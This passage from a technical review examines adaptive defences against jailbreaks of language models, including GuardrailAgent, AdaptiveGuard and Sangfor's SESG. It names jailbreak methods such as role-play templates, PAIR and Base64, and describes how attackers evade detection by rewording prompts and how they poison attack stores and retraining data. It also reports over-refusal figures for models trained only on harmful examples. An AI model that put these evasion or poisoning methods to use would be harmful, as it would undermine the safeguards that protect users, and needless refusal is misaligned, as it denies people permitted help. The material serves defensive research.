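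Anthropic bases its case on the first kind of attacker. It expects that people without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop such a weapon. It also reports a public challenge in which 339 people got past an earlier version of its classifiers on one question about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four spent an average of 50 hours. After getting seven answers, they still needed at least three more hours to get the last, so a jailbreak that worked on some questions did not immediately work on all of them.

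The company acknowledges that its protection is weaker when an attacker needs only a little help from the model. It considers such threats less likely but is unsure, because someone might get a useful plan in a short conversation and carry it out later without the model. In that case, the guardrail has to stop the first attempt, because even a fast update would come too late.

### Criticisms and later results

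No independent group appears to have published a rerun of RapidResponseBench, so its main figures still depend on one study. Yang and colleagues tested part of the idea in *AdaptiveGuard* by updating their guardrail with successive waves of new attacks. Their guardrail reached its best detection rate for each wave after 2 to 38 updates, with a median of two, while LlamaGuard needed 4 to 44, with a median of four. These figures measure how quickly each guardrail reached its own best rate, which could still be low.

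The same experiment checked for forgetting, where training on new attacks makes a classifier worse at its original task. RapidResponseBench doesn't measure this. After the final updates, Yang and colleagues' guardrail had a median F1 of 85% on the kinds of prompts it was originally trained on, and this score had varied by only 0.4% during the updates. That is encouraging, although a commercial guardrail might go through many more updates.

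*Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) argues that fixes made after an attack always leave developers "one step slower" than attackers. It proposes generating likely attacks in advance and training on them. This could stop some attacks from succeeding even once, which rapid response cannot do. But the paper concedes that real attackers may be more inventive than the generated examples, and that a model may fit those examples too closely. An operator could use both methods, training on predicted attacks and using rapid response to fix the ones that were not predicted.

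Other defences apply what they learn from attacks to the main model instead of a guardrail. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a defence that retrieves stored examples and adds them to the model's context, the text it reads before answering. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) fine-tunes the model on detected jailbreaks paired with refusals, along with ordinary questions and answers so that the model does not become too cautious.

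Collecting training data from attackers creates a weakness. *Rapid Poison* reports that attackers can corrupt the data that proliferation produces so that the updated classifier blocks chosen harmless prompts or misses jailbreaks. Corrupting 1% of the data was enough to flip nearly all the targeted verdicts. Generating more copies would not solve this, because attackers could corrupt those in the same way.

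Human review before an update would make such an attack harder. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system in which a new attack starts an investigation but never changes the guardrail automatically. The system limits how many examples can come from one source, and the component that proposes a change can neither edit the labels nor approve the change. It also keeps near-copies and prompts from the same attack campaign together, using each group either to design an update or to test it, but not both. These checks take time, so a known jailbreak keeps working for longer.

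## A searchable store of attacks in GuardrailAgent

A guardrail can learn by adding records to a store while its models stay the same, unlike the fine-tuned guard in the Rapid Response experiments, whose weights changed. *GuardrailAgent*, by Tianze Chang and four colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, describes such a system. Like Rebuff, it stores past attack prompts. It also stores the harmful answers that jailbreaks have produced and summaries of attack strategies. A general language model, GPT-4.1 mini in the main tests, runs the checks.

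### What the three stores hold

| Store | Contents in the main tests | What it can help recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | About 2,400 prompts from three public datasets | Known attacks and close rewordings |
| Strategy summaries | Summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks | New prompts that use a method from one of the papers |
| Harmful responses | About 900 answers from a public jailbreak benchmark | Answers that follow a familiar pattern, whatever the prompt |

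The guardrail first scores a new prompt by its similarity to the three closest attack prompts in the store, much like the lookup that Galinkin and Sablotny tested, and refuses if the score is high enough. Otherwise it compares the prompt with the strategy summaries. If that check also finds nothing, the main model answers. The guardrail passes on a refusal unchanged, but it compares any other answer with the stored responses and blocks it if it is too similar to them.

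A summary can cover many more prompts than a single stored attack. For example, a summary describing role-play as a character with no rules would still apply if the attacker invented a new character. The response store instead relies on the fact that jailbroken answers often accept a malicious role or give step-by-step instructions. An answer in cipher would probably match nothing in it.

The researchers also tested the two input stores separately. The summaries alone were enough to detect most kinds of attack, but the stored prompts worked better against PAIR and TAP. This is surprising, because those two methods produce the most varied wording. The store already held PAIR prompts from a public benchmark, which may partly explain the result.

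### How a missed attack becomes a record

Suppose a user sends a new kind of role-play prompt. It resembles no stored attack and fits no summary, so it reaches the main model, which writes a harmful answer. The output check finds that the answer resembles stored responses and blocks it. The system then saves the prompt as a candidate for the prompt store. Once it is added, the first check can block close copies before they reach the main model.

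The researchers present this process as needing no human. They say the system keeps only anonymised summaries or embeddings of users' prompts, not the text. This protects privacy, but an analyst could hardly tell from an embedding whether a record is correct.

The guardrail also collects material from outside sources at an interval the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly. It searches Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, for datasets with jailbreak-related titles. It ranks them by likes and downloads, then copies their prompts and responses. For the strategy store, it searches for new papers on jailbreaking language models and summarises those that present a major attack. The 30 papers used in the tests date from July 2023 to August 2025.

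The strategy store grows only through this search, so a missed attack in the operator's own traffic is stored only as a prompt. The system does not work out the general method behind it.

### Detection rates for ten kinds of attack

The researchers tested three old target models with weak safety training, ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They chose weakly trained models so that the guardrail's own effect would be easier to see. For attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, the input check flagged 93.1%, and the two checks together flagged 93.9%. Meta's Llama Guard 4, the best existing guardrail in the comparison, flagged 72.0%.

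| Attack on ChatGLM3-6B | GuardrailAgent | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AIM (role-play template) | 100% | 49.0% |
| DevMode (role-play template) | 100% | 64.8% |
| Base64 | 98.1% | 100% |
| Base64 with other techniques | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 71.9% |
| GPTFuzz | 100% | 86.3% |
| GCG | 93.8% | 61.9% |
| TAP | 78.1% | 50.6% |
| PAIR | 75.6% | 66.9% |
| WildJailbreak | 87.5% | 54.0% |

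The overall rate of 93.9% is the average of the first nine rows and leaves out WildJailbreak, which the researchers describe as a collection of real-world attacks. GuardrailAgent missed 12.5% of those attacks, about twice its overall miss rate.

GuardrailAgent did worst on PAIR and TAP, which adapt each prompt to the target's replies. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz also adapt their prompts, but their prompts stay close to a template, and GuardrailAgent caught them all. Varied wording therefore seems to make attacks harder to catch than adaptation itself does.

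The guardrail's stores already covered most of these attacks. Its prompt store contained GCG and PAIR prompts, as well as the DAN collection, which the paper cites as the source of AIM and DevMode. Its strategy store contained summaries of the papers on AutoDAN and TAP. The results for at least six of the ten rows therefore measure how well the guardrail recognises methods already covered in its stores.

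Detection also depends on the language model. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered overall detection to 87.8% and doubled the number of missed attacks.

The researchers then tried to evade the prompt store by replacing words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds per prompt. Of 1,440 attacks, 232 no longer resembled a stored prompt closely enough to be matched, but only 48 of those also got past the strategy check, and 20 (1.4% of the total) obtained a harmful answer, compared with 4.9% for the unchanged attacks. The strategy check clearly helped, but the rewording was aimed only at the prompt store, so an attacker who revised prompts against both would probably do better.

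The researchers also added a prompt injection to each attack, meant to confuse the guardrail's own language model. Input detection was 93.1% without the injections and between 85.9% and 93.1% with them, depending on the type of injection. The researchers attribute the drop to the injections distorting the prompts so that they no longer match the stores, and found no sign that the injections reliably controlled the guardrail's decisions.

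### False alarms, delay and cost

ChatGPT wrote all 1,000 harmless prompts in the test. About 900 were plain instructions, such as a request for a short email to a professor, and 100 were role-play requests. GuardrailAgent flagged 16 of the 1,000, and Llama Guard 4 flagged one.

The paper describes two of the false alarms, a request for a simple debugging exercise for interns and a request for a one-day itinerary for Rome. These requests matched two entries from the DAN collection, one that sets up a "Coding Mentor" and one that asks for a travel itinerary. The researchers blame cautious matching, but the printed parts of both entries look harmless too, so the entries may be mislabelled as jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues found many such errors in JailbreakHub, which comes from the same research as the DAN collection.

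Both examples are role-play requests. If all 16 false alarms were role-play requests, GuardrailAgent would have flagged 16% of the harmless role-play in the test, which would be a serious problem for a service where people write fiction or practise interviews.

Even the average false-alarm rate is high for real traffic. If a service received a million prompts a day, 1,000 of them attacks, GuardrailAgent would catch 939 attacks and raise about 16,000 false alarms, so only about 6% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. Llama Guard 4 would catch fewer attacks, 720, but raise only about 1,000 false alarms.

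GuardrailAgent is also slow. The input checks take an average of 6.8 seconds and about 10,100 tokens, and the output check takes another 3.6 seconds and about 5,700 tokens. Blocking an attack at the input stage costs about $0.006. A harmless prompt normally goes through every check, which costs about $0.009, or $9,000 a day for a million daily prompts. The researchers attribute most of the delay to waiting for the outside service that runs GPT-4.1 mini, so running a model locally might reduce it.

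### Learning from an empty store

To test the feedback loop by itself, the researchers started with no stored records and turned off the collection of outside material, so the input check could learn only from attacks that the output check caught. The input check detected 3.3% of attacks at first and 80.0% after the system had processed about 90 attack prompts, averaged over three runs.

Ninety prompts drawn evenly from nine kinds of attack would include about ten of each. Ten is plenty for AIM or DevMode, where every prompt repeats nearly the same template, but far too few for PAIR or TAP. If the guardrail caught every attack of the six most repetitive kinds and 40% of the other three, its average detection rate would be 80%.

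The loop has much less to learn from once the store is full, because the attacks that still get through are difficult for both checks to catch. Among attacks that had obtained a harmful answer from ChatGLM3-6B, 13.7% got past the full input check, and the output check caught only 15.9% of those. These percentages are consistent with 69 attacks getting past the input check and the output check catching 11 of them. The other 58 succeeded and were not added to the store, because neither check caught them.

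A better output check would give the loop more examples. Piet and colleagues' active monitoring caught nearly all the successful jailbreaks in their data, although most of those were probably easier to catch than the ones that get past GuardrailAgent's input check. Collecting attacks from outside sources can also supply some of the missing examples, but only if someone publishes them.

### Recognising methods that are not in the store

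A stored prompt helps only after someone has used the attack. A defender can learn more from that first use by storing the method instead of the prompt. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a system that does this whenever an attack succeeds. Its language model labels each prompt with an attack method and looks up at most two matching rules instructing the main model to refuse or limit its answer. A judge then scores the answer from 1 to 10 for harm. If the score is 7 or higher, the system writes a new rule about the method and leaves out the harmful topic.

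The system started with no rules and faced one kind of attack at a time. After the first 20 prompts, almost no attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash. Against the small model Qwen2.5-7B, attacks that hide requests in program code succeeded 1.4% of the time over the whole test, compared with 57.0% without the defence. Real attacks arrive mixed together, so learning would probably take longer. Some results also look too good. The paper reports a success rate of 0.1% several times, but that would be about half a prompt in a test set of 520, unless the figure is an average over several runs.

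This system has a weakness similar to GuardrailAgent's. If it initially labels an attack harmless, it writes no rule, even when the judge classifies the answer as harmful.

*Membrane* reports a harder test of new attack methods, in which the researchers filled the store with records of five kinds of attack and then sent a stream of a sixth. For persuasion attacks on an AI agent, the success rate was 73.9% with a fixed store and 34.5% once the store had learned from the stream, but the share of harmless tasks refused rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. For FlipAttack, which scrambles the text, the success rate against a chatbot fell from 15.0% to 0.7%, with almost no change in how often harmless requests were refused. Every attack in these tests came with a harmless counterpart prepared in advance, whereas an operator would have to write or generate one.

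### Wrong and planted records

Automatic collection can bring in errors, as the "Coding Mentor" entry suggests. It can also let attackers add records, because anyone can publish a dataset, and likes and downloads measure its popularity rather than its accuracy.

A planted record in GuardrailAgent's prompt store should mainly cause false alarms, because the store contains only attacks and adding an entry can't reduce a prompt's similarity to its three closest matches. False alarms can still weaken security if they lead the operator to raise the threshold. Retraining on planted records can do more damage. In *Rapid Poison*, planted attacks made a retrained classifier miss up to 96% of harmful requests. In GuardrailAgent's strategy summaries, a false summary might mislead the language model that reads it.

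The CISPA researchers did not test planted records. *Membrane*'s researchers did, with records that labelled harmless requests as attacks:

| Source of the planted records, at a 20% poisoning rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8% |
| Planted through the normal learning process | 15.4% |
| Written directly into the store | 32.1% |
| Written directly, but with a low weight for unvetted records | 10.8% |

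A second set of planted records, which labelled attacks as harmless, had little effect. Attack success never rose above 2.5%, compared with 2.1% for the clean store. The language model in *Membrane* treats records as background information it can overrule, which probably helped.

### Vetting, provenance and expiry

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences against memory poisoning by when they act: before a record enters the store, when the system retrieves it, or just before it affects a decision. Much of this research concerns the memories of general AI agents, so its results may not fully apply to a store of attacks.

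Vetting acts at the first of these points. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a gate that combines keyword rules, a language model's judgement and other signals into a trust score, and stores only records that score highly. Vetting is hard for an attack store because genuine records look dangerous too. In *Rapid Poison*, a language model that vetted incoming attacks missed 10.3% of planted ones and wrongly rejected 3.8% of genuine ones. Eighteen planted attacks had been enough to corrupt 1% of the training data. With this vetting, an attacker would need about 175 attempts to get 18 through, and the rejected attempts could expose the attacker.

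*memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard for agent memory, can hold new records until a person approves them, but does not by default. It also logs which request created each record, so an operator who finds one planted record can look for others from the same source.

*Membrane* multiplies each record's similarity score by a weight that depends on its provenance, meaning where the record came from. Suppose a planted record has a similarity of 0.95 to a harmless request, and a vetted record has 0.60. If unvetted records have a weight of 0.1, the planted record scores 0.095 and ranks far below the vetted one. This protection also slows down learning, because a genuine record of a new attack has little influence until someone vets it.

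Summarising a text makes its origin harder to track. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested defences against attacks that hid the origin of planted text, for instance by having the agent summarise it. Scoring records by content failed against 68% of these attacks, and tracking a record's lineage failed against 47%. A method that permanently tied each record's authority to its origin stopped all of them without blocking any legitimate actions, though the method's designers ran the tests themselves. This suggests that a summary in GuardrailAgent's strategy store should never get more trust than the paper it came from.

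Comparing records with each other is less dependable. The defence A-MemGuard compares the reasoning that different records lead to and discards the outliers. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), this works against a few planted records but fails when an attacker plants so many consistent records that the genuine ones become the outliers.

Some wrong records will get past any of these checks, so an operator also needs a way to remove them. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes repairing a poisoned agent memory by forgetting. Hu and Hooi's system discards duplicate rules and keeps at most four for each method, but it cannot yet prune old rules or resolve conflicting ones. *Membrane* can delete records, and people can read them first because they are in ordinary language.

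Automatic expiry would limit how long an unnoticed planted record could cause harm. But an attack from 2023 may still work on a model in use today, so deleting records by age alone could let old attacks succeed again. An operator could instead review records that have not matched a confirmed attack for several months or that cause repeated complaints from users.

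## Retraining a guardrail in production at Sangfor

GuardrailAgent adds records of new attacks to a store. Retraining a guardrail can instead teach it a general pattern from those attacks, but can also make it forget earlier training. Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard after finding that simple disguises got requests past LlamaGuard. AdaptiveGuard starts retraining automatically, while Sangfor retrains its commercial guardrail only after people confirm a failure.

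### How AdaptiveGuard picks out unfamiliar prompts

AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier based on GPT-2, with 137 million weights. Yang and colleagues trained it on 19,138 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. They used only prompts under 100 characters because Transurban's customers usually write short questions. AdaptiveGuard estimates whether each new prompt is safe and measures how much it differs from the training prompts.

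To do this, the classifier turns the prompt into a list of numbers, much like an embedding. The researchers calculated the average list for the safe training prompts and for the unsafe ones. They then measure how far a new prompt is from each average using the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new prompt's list, μ is the average, and Σ is a table of how much the training prompts vary around their averages. Dividing by this variation gives more weight to differences in directions where the training prompts vary little.

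Suppose each list had only two numbers, the average was (0, 0), and the training prompts had a typical spread of 1 in the first number and 4 in the second. If the two numbers vary independently, the distance is

√((x₁ / 1)² + (x₂ / 4)²)

A prompt at (0, 4) has a distance of 1, and a prompt at (4, 0) has a distance of 4, even though both are equally far from the average in a straight line. The distances differ because the training prompts often vary that much in the second number but hardly ever in the first.

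AdaptiveGuard measures a prompt's distance from the safe average and from the unsafe average, and flags the prompt as unfamiliar if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. The best threshold in the tests was the distance that 99% of the training prompts fall below.

The researchers report 96% accuracy at spotting unfamiliar inputs. They tested AdaptiveGuard on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were right, which gives an F1 of 96.1%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, a service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day would wrongly flag about 35,000 of them.

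The test was probably easier than real use. The researchers trained the classifier partly on 17,176 jailbreaks, given as examples of unfamiliar text, so it had already learned to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. The detector may also have reacted partly to length, since many jailbreak templates are far longer than 100 characters. If so, it might also flag a customer's long complaint about a toll invoice.

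### What an update can make a guardrail forget

Each flagged prompt triggers an update that takes about 0.6 seconds and trains only a small LoRA addition to AdaptiveGuard's weights. The researchers compared this with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Both methods blocked a median of 100% of new jailbreaks. On ordinary prompts, which the guard should still classify correctly, the median F1 was 85% with LoRA and 80% with full fine-tuning.

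The difference may be more serious than it looks. The ordinary prompts included 640 unsafe ones and only 314 safe ones. If the F1 treats unsafe prompts as the positives, a guard that blocked everything would score

2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) ≈ 80%

The fully fine-tuned guard scored between 80.0% and 80.1% after training on each of the ten attacks, so it may have learned to block nearly everything. The LoRA guard did better, at 85%, but it could still raise many false alarms.

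The updates could easily have this effect, because they contained only jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues did not test what happens when the detector flags an odd but harmless prompt and the guard trains on it as an attack. This would happen every day if an operator let AdaptiveGuard update itself.

The researchers also updated a single copy of AdaptiveGuard on all ten attacks in turn, and it blocked every test prompt. But they tested each attack just after training on it, so the result doesn't show whether learning the tenth attack made AdaptiveGuard worse at blocking the first. When they stopped training on each attack early, the block rate was lowest for Base64 (86%) and Zulu (92%).

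LoRA does not always prevent forgetting. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune three guard models on 2,000 harmless instructions with their answers, as a company might to adapt a guard to its business. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards. Adding a penalty for changes to the internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones brought the rate back to 75%.

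These percentages are rough because the test had only 20 harmful prompts and the researchers scored the answers by looking for keywords. WildGuard scored 35% before any fine-tuning, which suggests the keywords suited guard models poorly. Still, the fall from 17 refusals to none is too large to dismiss, and it happened without anyone attacking the model or putting harmful text in its training data.

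### Two kinds of failure in live traffic

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (August 2026) describes how Sangfor updates the guardrail it sells to banks and other businesses. The company calls the system SESG, for self-evolving safety guardrails. The guardrail is a language model with 1.7 billion weights that labels a request, alone or with its answer, as harmful or harmless and gives a reason.

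Before SESG, Sangfor's blue team (the staff who defend its systems) had to find each new attack, label examples by hand and retrain the guardrail. This took a few days to a couple of weeks per threat, and the team could handle at most three or four threats a month.

SESG looks for two kinds of failure. In the first, a known kind of harmful request is written in an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese. The blue team collects these techniques from customer feedback, its own test attacks, new research papers and security forums. In the second, the request is written in an ordinary form, but the guardrail hasn't learned that its content is harmful. For instance, a bank might notice that the guardrail lets through requests for help with gambling.

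Customers report most failures of the second kind. To find others, SESG gives each conversation a novelty score, which is its average cosine distance from the ten most similar training samples:

s(x) = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cos(x, xᵢ))

The sum runs over the embeddings xᵢ of those ten samples. For example, a question about opening a bank account would score 0.10 if its average similarity to its ten nearest samples were 0.90, and a question about betting systems would score 0.38 if its average were 0.62. SESG keeps a conversation if its score is higher than those of 99% of the training samples, each scored against the rest of the training data.

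Even if traffic closely resembled the training data, about 10,000 in every million conversations would exceed this threshold. SESG therefore groups similar conversations and passes only groups of at least 30 to the blue team, which decides whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask, or noise. After each retraining, SESG recalculates the threshold so that a category the guardrail has learned no longer counts as new.

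The minimum of 30 reduces the team's work but delays the discovery of rare threats, and it could hide a threat that one careful attacker uses only a few times. The paper doesn't report how many threats the novelty score found before a customer did, so it's hard to tell how much the score helps.

### Building the training set for one threat

Once the blue team confirms a failure, it writes a description of the threat, including what separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and attaches at least 30 examples. SESG uses these to generate about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless. For most threats, each half is split evenly between Chinese and English.

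A language model works out the rewriting rules for a new technique from the examples. SESG then applies these rules to requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones, and each rewritten request keeps its original label. Like proliferation in the Rapid Response experiments, this turns a few examples into many. Unlike proliferation, SESG also rewrites harmless requests in the new style, so the training set contains harmless questions in classical Chinese.

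For a new harmful category, the language model imitates the examples while varying the subject and framing. All the harmless samples are close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. If the harmful sample is a question about how to size bets, its harmless counterpart might be about the damage gambling does.

Three language models share the work of writing the samples, partly because any one of them would refuse some of the requests. SESG then checks each sample's format and uses the blue team's description to judge whether its label is right. It also checks the whole batch, in which a technique must appear with all ten kinds of harm in the pool and 20% to 30% of its harmless samples must look harmful. Samples or batches that fail go back for repair.

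The last step adjusts the batch to the deployed guardrail's mistakes. SESG runs the guardrail eight times on each sample. A sample counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. SESG keeps all the hard samples but only some of the easy ones:

easy samples kept = rate × number of hard samples with the same label

The rate is 0.5 for the label that the guardrail handles better and 0.25 for the other, up to the number of easy samples available. For example, if the deployed guardrail misses most harmful requests of a new kind but rarely blocks harmless ones, the rate is 0.5 for harmless requests and 0.25 for harmful ones.

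| Label | Hard samples | Easy samples | Easy samples kept | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,200 | 800 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Harmless | 400 | 1,600 | 200 | 600 |

If SESG kept only the hard samples, harmful ones would outnumber harmless ones by 3 to 1, and the retrained guardrail might start blocking too much. Adding the easy samples lowers the ratio to 2.5 to 1. If the two rates were swapped, SESG would keep 1,800 harmful and 500 harmless samples, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. In the six rounds the paper describes, SESG kept 50% to 70% of each batch.

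### Retraining and the decision to release

SESG retrains the guardrail from the original base model each time, using the samples it has kept from every round. This takes more compute than a LoRA update, but the training data always includes the earlier threats, which should prevent forgetting. If a round goes wrong, Sangfor can discard the new version and keep the old one, and nothing from the bad round carries over.

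SESG then tests the new version, called a checkpoint, and applies a release rule based on F1, which the paper gives on a scale from 0 to 100:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, SESG generates new training data.
- If F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points, SESG deploys the checkpoint.
- In all other cases, SESG tries to repair the checkpoint.

Three invented checkpoints show how this works.

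| Checkpoint | F1 on the new threat | Largest loss on an earlier threat | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 1 point | Generate new data |
| B | 97 | 3 points | Deploy |
| C | 96 | 7 points | Repair |

Checkpoint A still detects old threats almost as well as before, but it is so weak on the new threat that SESG looks for the fault in the training data. Checkpoint C detects the new threat better than the rule requires but has become much worse at detecting an old one.

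The repair uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The checkpoint produces eight answers to each training prompt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The scoring penalises missed attacks more than false alarms and gives extra weight to prompts that the checkpoint still gets wrong. If the repaired checkpoint meets the release conditions, SESG deploys it. Otherwise SESG goes back to generating data, and if repairs for a threat keep failing, the threat goes to the blue team.

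Two of the six rounds needed a repair, which raised F1 from 92.65 to 96.65 on classical Chinese and from 93.46 to 98.44 on role-play. The role-play repair also raised the scores on all four earlier threats.

One of the rule's two gaps is that it compares each checkpoint only with the version before it. The guardrail's score on a threat could therefore fall 4 points in each of five rounds, 20 points in total, without the rule blocking a release. By the sixth round, though, the score on each of the five earlier threats had fallen by no more than 0.6 points since the guardrail was first trained on it.

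F1 can also stay high despite frequent false alarms. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a checkpoint that caught every harmful prompt would still score 95 if it wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless ones. A separate limit on the false positive rate would address this.

### Results from April to June 2026

Sangfor had to extend its guardrail to cover 15 new threats in this period, and SESG handled 14 of them. A round of retraining took 16 hours, or 24 with a repair, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The 16 hours consisted of about two hours of human work, five of generating samples, three of checking them and six of training on eight H100 graphics processors.

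The 16 hours start when the blue team begins to confirm a threat. They don't include the time before anyone notices the threat or, apparently, the final review before release, so an attacker may have much longer.

The paper gives detailed results for six of the threats, which the researchers chose as representative. The table shows F1 for the original guardrail, the version after all six rounds, AdaptiveGuard, and whichever of eight fixed guardrails did best.

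| New threat | Original guardrail | After six rounds | AdaptiveGuard | Best fixed guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.24 | 93.59 | 93.39 |
| False claims about territory | 21.56 | 99.12 | 18.80 | 27.05 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 99.22 | 70.05 | 88.79 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 98.20 | 86.35 | 84.24 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 97.87 | 94.49 | 86.59 |
| Mathematical symbols | 57.95 | 97.00 | 92.52 | 78.35 |

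The largest gain was on false claims about territory, where F1 rose from 21.56 for the original guardrail to 98.98 after the second round of retraining, which targeted them. One example is a question about the chilli paste in Chongqing's hot pot that treats the city as part of South Korea. Because the wording is ordinary, AdaptiveGuard's detector never flagged these prompts. AdaptiveGuard therefore never trained on the category, and its F1 was 18.80.

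This comparison tests what triggers AdaptiveGuard's training more than how well AdaptiveGuard learns. For the four threats where its detector fired, Sangfor's researchers gave AdaptiveGuard all of SESG's training samples, and it scored between 86 and 95. For the other two, AdaptiveGuard got no samples, while SESG had a blue team to confirm the threat. With the same samples, AdaptiveGuard might also have done much better on those two.

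The fixed guardrails' low scores on territory are also a poor measure of their quality. Sangfor's harm categories reflect the content rules where its product is deployed and include subversion of state power and damage to the national reputation. Developers in another country have no reason to train a guardrail to block a mistaken remark about Chongqing. SESG can train a guardrail to block whatever its operator labels as harmful, including political speech as well as weapons advice.

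Two of the paper's authors work for Sangfor and the first author was an intern there, so the company has largely assessed its own product. It also built the test sets mainly from its own traffic. According to the paper, these sets contain harmful requests that the original guardrail had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged. Testing on those mistakes makes the original guardrail look worse than it would on ordinary traffic, which exaggerates the improvement. But the paper's description of the test sets can't be complete, because the original guardrail catches 97% of the harmful role-play prompts in them.

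Some of the test sets are small. The one for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful and 56 harmless prompts, so a score of 99.22 means two mistakes. The release rule may also have inflated the final scores. If SESG used the same test sets to choose which checkpoints to deploy, only versions that scored at least 95 on their own threat could appear in the results.

The researchers also recreated three published attacks that SESG had not trained on. The final guardrail had an F1 of 94.03 on an attack in classical Chinese, 97.08 on a role-play attack and 92.36 on one that uses formal logic. These sets contain no harmless prompts, so false alarms can't lower the score, and recall follows directly from F1:

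recall = F1 / (200 − F1)

For the logic attack, this gives 92.36 / 107.64, or about 86%, so the guardrail missed about one attack in seven. That is more than you might expect from an F1 of 92, but well below the original guardrail's miss rate of about 44%. On the role-play attack, AdaptiveGuard scored slightly higher, at 98.85.

On six public benchmarks of general safety, the final guardrail scored higher than the original on five and 0.24 points lower on the sixth, so it seems to have forgotten little. The researchers also repeated all six rounds with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion weights, and each ended with an F1 above 95 on every new threat. They have released the test sets, so other groups can compare their own guardrails on the same prompts.

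### Why half the training samples are harmless

A classifier learns whatever separates the two labels in its training data, which may not be what makes a prompt an attack. Suppose a developer trains it on 1,000 role-play attacks and 1,000 plain harmless questions. The rule "block all role-play" gets every example right, so nothing in the data favors a better rule. If the developer adds 1,000 harmless role-play requests, the same rule gets a third of the examples wrong, and the classifier has to learn what the attacks ask for.

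Sangfor's original guardrail had this problem with role-play. It caught 97.38% of the harmful prompts in the test, but it also blocked 66.87% of the harmless ones, or 430 out of 643. Its F1 was 84, only slightly better than the score of about 80 it would have got by blocking every prompt in that test set. On gambling it made the opposite mistake and caught only 42.58% of the harmful prompts.

The researchers retrained the guardrail for both threats with different selections from the 4,000 samples. In every version except the full batch, they kept all the hard samples and varied only the easy ones.

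| Training samples | Gambling: harmful caught | Gambling: harmless flagged | Role-play: harmful caught | Role-play: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guardrail) | 42.58% | 17.79% | 97.38% | 66.87% |
| All 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.62% | 1.40% |
| Hard samples only | 89.92% | 8.77% | 89.37% | 3.11% |
| SESG's rates swapped | 96.64% | 8.02% | 95.32% | 1.40% |
| SESG's rates | 98.88% | 1.50% | 97.70% | 1.71% |

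After SESG's retraining, the guardrail wrongly flagged 6 of the 399 harmless gambling prompts, down from 71, and 11 of the 643 harmless role-play prompts. It also caught at least as many harmful prompts as before, so the false alarms didn't fall just because the guardrail had become more lenient.

With the rates swapped, the gambling version flagged 32 harmless prompts instead of 6. The researchers conclude that the direction of the rebalancing matters. The role-play results support this less clearly, because swapping the rates let more attacks through but caused two fewer false alarms. For both threats, training on the full batch did about as well as training on SESG's selection, so the main benefit of the selection is a smaller training set. The saving grows with each round because every later round reuses the same samples.

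Dropping the easy samples hurt both versions, but it hurt the role-play version less than the paper reports. The paper lists that version's F1 as 89.37, which is identical to its recall and looks like a copying error. The other figures in the row imply an F1 of about 93.6.

All of these versions include some harmless samples, so the experiment can't show how much the pairing itself contributes. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence. They trained a language model to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They studied the model's own refusals, but a guardrail also has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic.

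Training the model only on harmful political requests made it far too cautious. Its refusal rate on XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%. In another experiment, the researchers added pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same subject and tested the model on 1,539 pairs from a separate source. Its refusal rate fell from 32.94% to 4.16% on the harmless requests and from 91.88% to 87.72% on the harmful ones, so it refused about 443 fewer harmless requests and answered 64 more harmful ones.

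Pairing therefore makes missed attacks more likely, although Sangfor's tests showed no increase in them. The trade-off is usually worthwhile for a service where nearly all requests are harmless, unless a single missed attack could do great damage.

Sangfor's false positive rates are for harmless prompts about gambling or written as role-play, which are harder to classify than most traffic. The paper gives no rate for ordinary customer traffic, so an operator can't estimate how many customers the guardrail would wrongly block in a day.

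### What Sangfor leaves to people

SESG could start a round of retraining whenever its novelty score identified a large enough group of conversations, but Sangfor still requires the blue team to confirm each threat. The researchers describe this requirement as a drawback they accept deliberately because it makes the system harder to poison. An attacker who sent hundreds of similar harmless requests could get them sent to the blue team for review, but couldn't make the guardrail train on them without fooling a person. AdaptiveGuard has no such human check.

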